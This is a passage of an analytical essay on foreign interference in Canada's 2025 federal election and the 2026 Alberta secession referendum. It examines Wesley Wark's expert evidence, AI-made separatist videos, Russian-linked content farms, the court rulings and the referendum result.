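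### The April 2025 election

Within three months of Hogue's report, an election tested Canada's own capacity to monitor and warn. Trudeau had resigned, and his successor, Mark Carney, called the vote for 28 April. According to the Government of Canada's *Retrospective Report on the 45th General Election*, the public warning panel had held 17 preparatory meetings since January 2024. Under new guidance, its members were to consider steps short of a formal warning. On the panel's instructions, officials briefed journalists every week, which no Canadian government had done in any previous federal election.

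One briefing concerned Youli-Youmian, a popular WeChat news account with links to a Chinese Communist Party commission. Officials confirmed to the House of Commons Standing Committee on Procedure and House Affairs (*Evidence, Number 019*, 2026) that its articles about Carney had drawn 85,000 to 130,000 interactions and an estimated one to three million views. The Conservative MP Michael Cooper complained that the public statement had described Carney as a target when the articles largely praised him. Morrison said analysts had found two articles, one fairly positive and one much more negative, and had disclosed them because of the link to a foreign state. That is a sensible test for disclosure, but Cooper had a point, because a voter who hears that China is "targeting" a candidate will assume that China wants him to lose.

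A week before the vote, the SITE Task Force disclosed a campaign against Joe Tay, the Conservative candidate in the Toronto riding of Don Valley North. Hong Kong police had offered a reward in December 2024 for information leading to his arrest. The Government of Canada's *Transnational Repression Operation* (2025) describes how accounts on several platforms spread posts about the reward and Tay's fitness for office, sometimes within seconds of each other. Many of the posts appeared on 24 and 25 March, apparently timed for the announcement of his candidacy. On platforms based in China, users who searched for his name in Chinese found only information about the reward.

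The posts attracted little engagement, but The Bureau's *Ottawa Raises Alarm With Beijing Over Hong Kong Detention* reports that the police advised Tay to stop campaigning in person in the final week because of credible threats. He lost by about 5,000 votes, and nobody can say how many of those votes he lost because of the operation. The articles about Carney reached far more people, but the operation against Tay was more serious because it combined propaganda with intimidation.

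The search filtering also complicates Wark's 2024 argument that a foreign state, unlike Orwell's regime, can only add noise to a democracy's public debate. Censors in China could hide a candidate's message from Chinese-speaking Canadians who rely on these apps during a Canadian election, without needing to use AI or persuade anyone.

Morrison told MPs that officials had seen no significant use of AI to interfere in the election, although he thought it "only a matter of time". His account is consistent with Livernoche and colleagues' finding that politically harmful deepfakes on X reached a tiny audience. Officials did find people fraudulently using politicians' names to promote cryptocurrency.

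The panel never issued a formal warning, and it concluded that no incident had threatened a free and fair vote. Vanessa Lloyd, the CSIS official who chaired the task force, similarly told MPs in *Security and Intelligence Threats to Elections (SITE) Task Force* (2026) that the interference the task force observed was small in scale and remained hard to attribute to a foreign actor. Both assessments come from officials who were responsible for protecting the election, and the rules also require an independent review.

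### What Ottawa did with the recommendations

Hogue wanted 24 of her recommendations in place before the next election, and CTV News reported that at least six of those would need legislation. Parliament did not sit again before the campaign. Its suspension in January had already killed Bill C-65, which would have added new bans on foreign interference to the election law.

The government made more progress where it could act alone. It published the factors the warning panel considers, and the panel issued a statement at the start of the campaign. The Government of Canada's *Elections Security Task Force Report on 2025 Liberal Leadership Contest* (2025) notes that in January 2025 the government extended the task force's work to by-elections and party leadership contests. The task force also published its first public report on threats to a general election, and then one on the 2025 Battle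 River–Crowfoot by-election in Alberta. These changes address much of what Hogue and Wark had said about secrecy.

Other proposals stalled or were changed. Hogue had suggested adding a respected outsider to the panel, and in March 2025 its members asked party and Senate leaders to agree to one, but not all of them did. Before the election, the government announced an extra $5.95 million for the Rapid Response Mechanism instead of a new monitoring body. The unit gained capacity but stayed inside the foreign ministry, an arrangement Hogue had criticised.

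In February 2026 Drouin told MPs that the government had implemented or was implementing "nearly 70%" of the recommendations. The public registry of people acting for foreign states, which Parliament had approved in June 2024, was still not running. In the House of Commons Standing Committee on Procedure and House Affairs' *Evidence, Number 020* (2026), Cooper listed three target dates the government had missed, and the public safety minister, Gary Anandasangaree, promised the registry would open that spring.

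The government was considering a bill on online harms and AI-related privacy but had not made clear whether the bill would deal with disinformation. Meanwhile, it began offering MPs information sessions on deepfakes. Kolga wanted annual training for politicians and their staff on foreign interference as a whole.

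## The Alberta referendum: Wark as expert witness in 2026

In January 2026, campaigners for Alberta's independence began collecting signatures to force a referendum on leaving Canada. They had until 2 May to gather 177,732, a tenth of the votes cast in the last provincial election. Mitch Sylvestre had proposed the petition, and the Alberta Prosperity Project, a separatist group, was the main backer. Sturgeon Lake Cree Nation, a First Nation in northern Alberta, sued to stop the process, claiming it breached the First Nation's treaty and would let foreign states interfere. Its lawyers retained Wark as an expert witness on 6 January, and he filed his affidavit on 14 January. He wrote two more reports, dated 30 April and 21 May, for submissions to the provincial cabinet.

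### The threat Wark described

Most of the affidavit concerns the United States. In December 2025 the White House had published a National Security Strategy claiming American pre-eminence in the Western Hemisphere, and Wark considered it alongside the Trump administration's existing actions there. American forces had captured Venezuela's president, and Denmark had summoned the top American diplomat in Copenhagen over reported influence operations in Greenland. The Alberta Prosperity Project was seeking support from the US government. Its lawyer, Jeffrey Rath, described meetings with State Department officials and a plan to seek a US$500 billion line of credit to back the movement in negotiations with Ottawa. Wark called the group's approach a "welcome mat" for interference.

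Wark admitted that nobody could know whether Washington would act. In 2023 he had warned MPs not to infer capability from intent. In Alberta he had the opposite problem, with plenty of evidence of capability and opportunity but little of intent. His best example is Greenland, because it belongs to an American ally and Trump had openly said he wanted both it and Canada.

American interest soon became more visible. The BBC reported that the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, called Alberta "a natural partner" on 22 January. According to RBC Wealth Management's *Alberta's separatists hit by legal setback ahead of Carney visit*, the State Department confirmed in February that its staff had met separatists, but said there would be no more meetings.

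In his April report, Wark argued that Alberta would struggle to detect interference. The Provincial Security Intelligence Office publishes no reports, and he knew of only one public description of its structure, from a 2022 legislative hearing. The office's situation reports on the Freedom Convoy did not discuss foreign interference, and neither did the province's 2024 cybersecurity strategy. The office may do more than outsiders can see, but the government chose not to tell the court so.

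Wark also pointed to a federal finding from April 2019, when the Rapid Response Mechanism monitored Alberta's provincial election as practice for that year's federal one. Its analysts found no significant foreign campaign but noticed a small group of anonymous accounts promoting separatism in Alberta and the Prairies. They wrote that foreign states were known to amplify separatist movements, and that such accounts were hard to link to a foreign actor. Wark called this a "striking prelude" to 2026, though the finding does not show that a foreign state was behind the accounts.

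His most concrete worry was the leak of the province's voter list. Elections Alberta had legally given the list to the Republican Party of Alberta, a separatist group. Another separatist group, the Centurion Project, obtained it and posted it publicly. Both groups denied wrongdoing. Wark cited no evidence that a foreign state had used the list, but it could help foreign operators learn about the people they want to persuade, whom he had said in 2024 they often know too little about.

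In January, Wark called interference foreseeable but unpredictable. Later in the year, in *Alberta separatism and foreign interference*, he called it "the only sure thing" about the referendum. New evidence had appeared in the meantime, some of it about AI, but it supports a more modest conclusion than his.

### "Slopaganda" and the search for a foreign state

In April, the Canadian Digital Media Research Network, part of a joint project of the University of Toronto and McGill University, published *Slopaganda*, a study of a network of inauthentic YouTube accounts promoting Alberta separatism. (The title joins "propaganda" to "slop", slang for cheap AI-made content.) The accounts' videos had attracted nearly 40 million views. They used AI avatars, deepfakes and paid American voice actors, and made many false claims in favour of secession and union with the United States. Because nothing in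 the videos identified a real person or organisation, the researchers flagged the accounts as a potential "covert influence operation".

Alberta has about 5 million people, so many of those views must have come from repeat viewers or from outside the province. Wark did not say how many Albertans had watched.

Radio Canada International then traced several of the videos to Dutch YouTube creators. Wark thought they were only part of a longer chain, and said that even if nobody could find the sponsor, the intent to mislead Albertans and interfere in the referendum was clear. His claim about intent goes further than the evidence, because someone who makes videos for money wants people to keep watching and may not care how Alberta votes.

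A second study identified three sources of foreign activity: Russia, the United States and "economic opportunists" using AI. Marcus Kolga, Brian McQuinn and two colleagues wrote it for the Global Center for Democratic Resilience, which Kolga co-founded. They examined survey data on public awareness and used software from McQuinn's company, CIPHER AI, which combines automated analysis with expert review to find coordinated activity. Sunshine and Tuccaro (2026), the chiefs of the two First Nations behind the cabinet submissions, attached the study to Wark's May report in *Further Submissions to Cabinet on Unilateral Secession Referendum*.

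The Russian evidence comes closest to the covert state campaign that Wark feared. The researchers connected separatist material to websites and accounts linked to Storm-1516, a Russian disinformation operation. They also examined the Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian news sites. Between 24 December 2025 and 25 April 2026, its Canadian section ran 67 articles on "Alberta", "Albertans" or the "51st state", compared with 14 mentions of Ontario. The comparison exaggerates the difference, because it sets three search terms against one and "51st state" often refers to Canada as a whole. Alberta was also the province with a petition under way. The 67 articles amount to only about one every two days, which shows steady Russian interest but doesn't show that they reached a large audience.

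The researchers described American activity as open, including support for separatism from influencers such as Tucker Carlson and Steve Bannon. They attributed the AI-made videos to people seeking revenue. In his May report, Wark repeated this explanation and called the study empirically sound, but did not revise what he had said about the videos in April.

He should have, because if the videos were made for profit, the most widely viewed material in his case is not evidence of foreign interference. The same problem had come up four years earlier with the convoy's Bulgarian Facebook group. The videos could still mislead voters, and a foreign state could hire the same creators or copy their methods. But the remedy would be different, because YouTube could stop paying for such videos without anyone having to prove that a government was involved.

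### Where influence becomes interference

Most of the known American activity was open, so Wark needed a reason to treat it as more than ordinary influence. He cited Hogue's final report, in which she described a "grey zone" where influence and interference "exist along a continuum". His example was Bessent's public remarks alongside the separatists' meetings in Washington. The separatists boasted about the meetings but refused to say whom they had met. Wark concluded that there is "no such thing as a benign information operation".

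The continuum describes well how a campaign can develop. A cabinet member's remark can encourage influencers, whose posts a covert network then amplifies, and an analyst who ignores the remark misses how the campaign began. But the law still needs a dividing line, because CSIS may investigate only activity that is covert, deceptive or threatening. Wark's conclusion is also too sweeping, because it would condemn Canada's own efforts to persuade Americans that tariffs hurt them.

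Other commentators have used "interference" just as broadly. Boucher (2026), in *Americans Are Meddling in the Alberta Referendum*, applied it to American podcasts and Bessent's remarks. Hislop (2026), in *Alberta separatists US contacts are foreign interference*, reported that Duane Bratt, a political scientist at Mount Royal University, called the separatists' American contacts foreign interference but not treason. The meetings fit the term better than the podcasts because the participants kept the details secret.

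### Why a clearance was not enough

In March the premier, Danielle Smith, sought a top-secret clearance so that CSIS could brief her on interference in Alberta. She complained that neither CSIS nor the RCMP had been forthcoming. She had the clearance by early May. Wark welcomed it, but pointed out that CSIS would decide what she needed to know and that it had only some of the relevant information. The SITE Task Force covers only federal elections. Smith could not use classified material in talks with Washington unless the agency that produced it agreed. Wark also doubted that her officials had enough experience with intelligence to question what they received. Elections Alberta was setting up a unit to monitor deepfakes and other false material, but the unit was far from ready.

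A clearance also does not let voters see what the premier sees. Part of Smith's United Conservative Party supported separatism, and Wark thought many Albertans would not trust her government to tell them about interference that might discredit that cause. He suggested three alternatives. Police and security agencies could brief the press, as federal officials had done during the 2025 election. The province could create an independent expert body to publish assessments, or it could help research groups publish their findings. He said the province could also combine all three.

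Wark was right to suggest combining research groups, an expert body and agency briefings, because each has drawbacks. Research groups could act fastest, since they already existed and had produced both 2026 studies, but they cannot see classified intelligence, and some of their members also campaign on the issue. An expert body might be more widely trusted if both sides accepted its members, although Alberta had only five months to create one. Agency briefings would draw on the best information, but federal officials are reluctant to comment on a provincial vote and on the United States.

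### What the judge decided

Justice Shaina Leonard of the Court of King's Bench of Alberta issued two decisions on 13 May. Wark's May report also gives the date as 15 May, but Fasken's *Secession referendum halted Alberta must consult First Nations before proceeding* (2026) confirms 13 May.

In *Sturgeon Lake Cree Nation v Alberta* (2026 ABKB 373), Leonard found "a significant risk of foreign interference in the initiative petition process" and called it "concerning" that neither Alberta nor Canada had told the court what, if anything, it was doing about the risk (para 170). But she refused to stop a referendum over a fear that was "speculative and hypothetical", saying that this would undermine "the very fabric of our democracy" (para 171). She wrote that "at this stage" government institutions must "manage and address the risks" so that any eventual referendum would reflect the will of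 Albertans (para 172). She held that the First Nation had raised serious issues but had not shown the irreparable harm needed for an injunction.

In *Danielle Smith and the separatists beaten back*, written on the day of the ruling, Wark doubted that these arguments were consistent. He asked, in effect, why anyone should rely on governments if they had done nothing. But a risk can be serious enough to require precautions and still too uncertain to justify cancelling a vote. Leonard's finding is also a weaker endorsement of Wark than it appears, because neither government submitted evidence to challenge Wark's.

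Leonard halted the petition on other grounds. In *Athabasca Chipewyan First Nation v Alberta* (2026 ABKB 375), she quashed the chief electoral officer's decision to issue it (Bankes 2026, *When is a Citizen Initiative Petition a Dead Parrot?*). An earlier ruling had found that the separation question would violate treaty rights. Leonard also found that the Crown had failed in its duty to consult First Nations (Snyder 2026, *Alberta court strikes down independence petition over First Nations complaints*). The province and the Alberta Prosperity Project both appealed, according to Wark.

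Wark celebrated the rulings as "a good day for reason and respect", and in a later column he called Rath a "cowboy lawyer". He had certified to the court that he understood his duty not to advocate for any party. Experts may hold opinions, but remarks like these give separatists a reason to dismiss his evidence, even though he wanted warnings that both sides could trust.

### Alberta's replies and the cost of warnings

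On 6 May, a week before the ruling, Public Safety Minister Mike Ellis read the legislature a message from the RCMP's deputy commissioner, who said that "no credible information" of foreign interference in the separatist movement "has been received". Wark complained that the wording did not make clear who had received what, or whether anyone had investigated. Ellis's spokesman would not say when the police had provided the assessment. The Global Center study is also dated 6 May, so the police may well not have seen it.

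Separatist leaders were more dismissive. Sylvestre called foreign interference "a fairy tale up to this point", and Rath said the concern amounted to "Orange Man Bad".

After the ruling, Smith decided to put a question about separation to voters anyway. When the opposition leader, Naheed Nenshi, asked for public updates from CSIS and accused her of failing to protect the vote, her press secretary called it "fear-mongering" and said that two ministers would monitor influence campaigns and share any concerns "with authorities". Wark compared the government to the three wise monkeys, which see, hear and speak no evil. The ministers had not promised to tell the public what they found or to produce a report after the vote.

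Warnings about disinformation can do harm, even though the charge of "fear-mongering" was a partisan jibe. In *Negative Downstream Effects of Alarmist Disinformation Discourse* (2024), the political scientists Andreas Jungherr and Adrian Rauchfleisch reported an experiment in which alarming messages about disinformation left Americans less satisfied with democracy and more supportive of restrictions on online speech. Hogue made a similar observation in a passage that Wark quoted in his affidavit, writing that "our fear of foreign interference" had "taken its toll".

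This is awkward for Wark, who claimed in his column that interference matters because of the confusion and loss of confidence it causes, and that whether it affects a result "doesn't really matter". If so, an alarming warning can do some of the same damage. His claim is also hard to test, because people lose confidence for many reasons. He pointed to the 2016 Brexit referendum, after which 52% of respondents to an Electoral Commission survey disagreed that the campaign had been fair and balanced. But they could have disagreed without suspecting Russian interference.

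Warnings about interference are still worth giving. British parliamentarians criticised their government for never assessing whether Russia had interfered in the Brexit vote, and Wark argued that the question therefore remains open a decade later. A warning that identifies an account, estimates its audience and states what officials do not know should do less harm than a general alarm such as Wark's "only sure thing". Federal officials came close to giving such a specific warning in 2025 with their briefing on WeChat articles about Carney.

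### The vote on 19 October

Albertans voted on ten questions on 19 October 2026. The tenth asked whether to begin a process that could lead to separation, not whether to approve independence itself, as CBS News' *Alberta voters reject move toward separation from Canada in referendum* (2026) explains. With 89% of votes counted, about 75% had chosen to remain in Canada and just under 25% wanted a binding referendum on leaving, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Albertans divided on immigration questions after rejecting separation. Live updates* (2026). Smith had supported remaining. Wesley (2026), in *Congratulations, Canada! Alberta, this isn't over*, described the 50-point margin as the largest in similar secession referendums.

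Foreign operators tried to influence the debate. In August, Kanygin (2026), in *Russian-linked actors stoking division in Alberta separation debate, research says*, cited research showing that the debate had become one of the prime targets for foreign influence online. Two days before the vote, Lett (2026), in *The threat from outside Canada*, wrote that CSIS and a University of Regina research centre had documented automated content farms linked to Russia that had posted thousands of misleading articles about the campaign on social media. Carney said that Ottawa was monitoring disinformation closely and that foreign governments had agreed to stay out, a response Lett found "alarmingly unconcerned".

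Wark was therefore right to expect Russian-linked activity. The content farms support his argument about automation and foreign states better than the YouTube videos do, although a link to Russia does not prove that the Russian government directed them.

It is unclear whether any of this changed votes. CBC reported in April that a poll found support for separatism flat, and three-quarters of voters chose Canada six months later. This fits Wark's 2026 warnings less well than his 2024 hypothesis that foreign campaigns rarely change how a society thinks. The result does not rule out a small effect, and American attention may even have hurt the separatists, as a CBC analysis suggested in January.

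The margin also made the result much harder to dispute than a close one would have been. Wark's affidavit had cited a scenario by two academics in which about 30% of Albertans voted to leave, Trump called the result fake and American troops moved to the Montana border. Two weeks before the vote, Bratt also feared a Trump-style attack on its legitimacy.

On 20 October, after the vote, Gerson (2026) noted in *Can we put separatist madness to bed, now?* that the court challenge over the original petition still appeared to be live.
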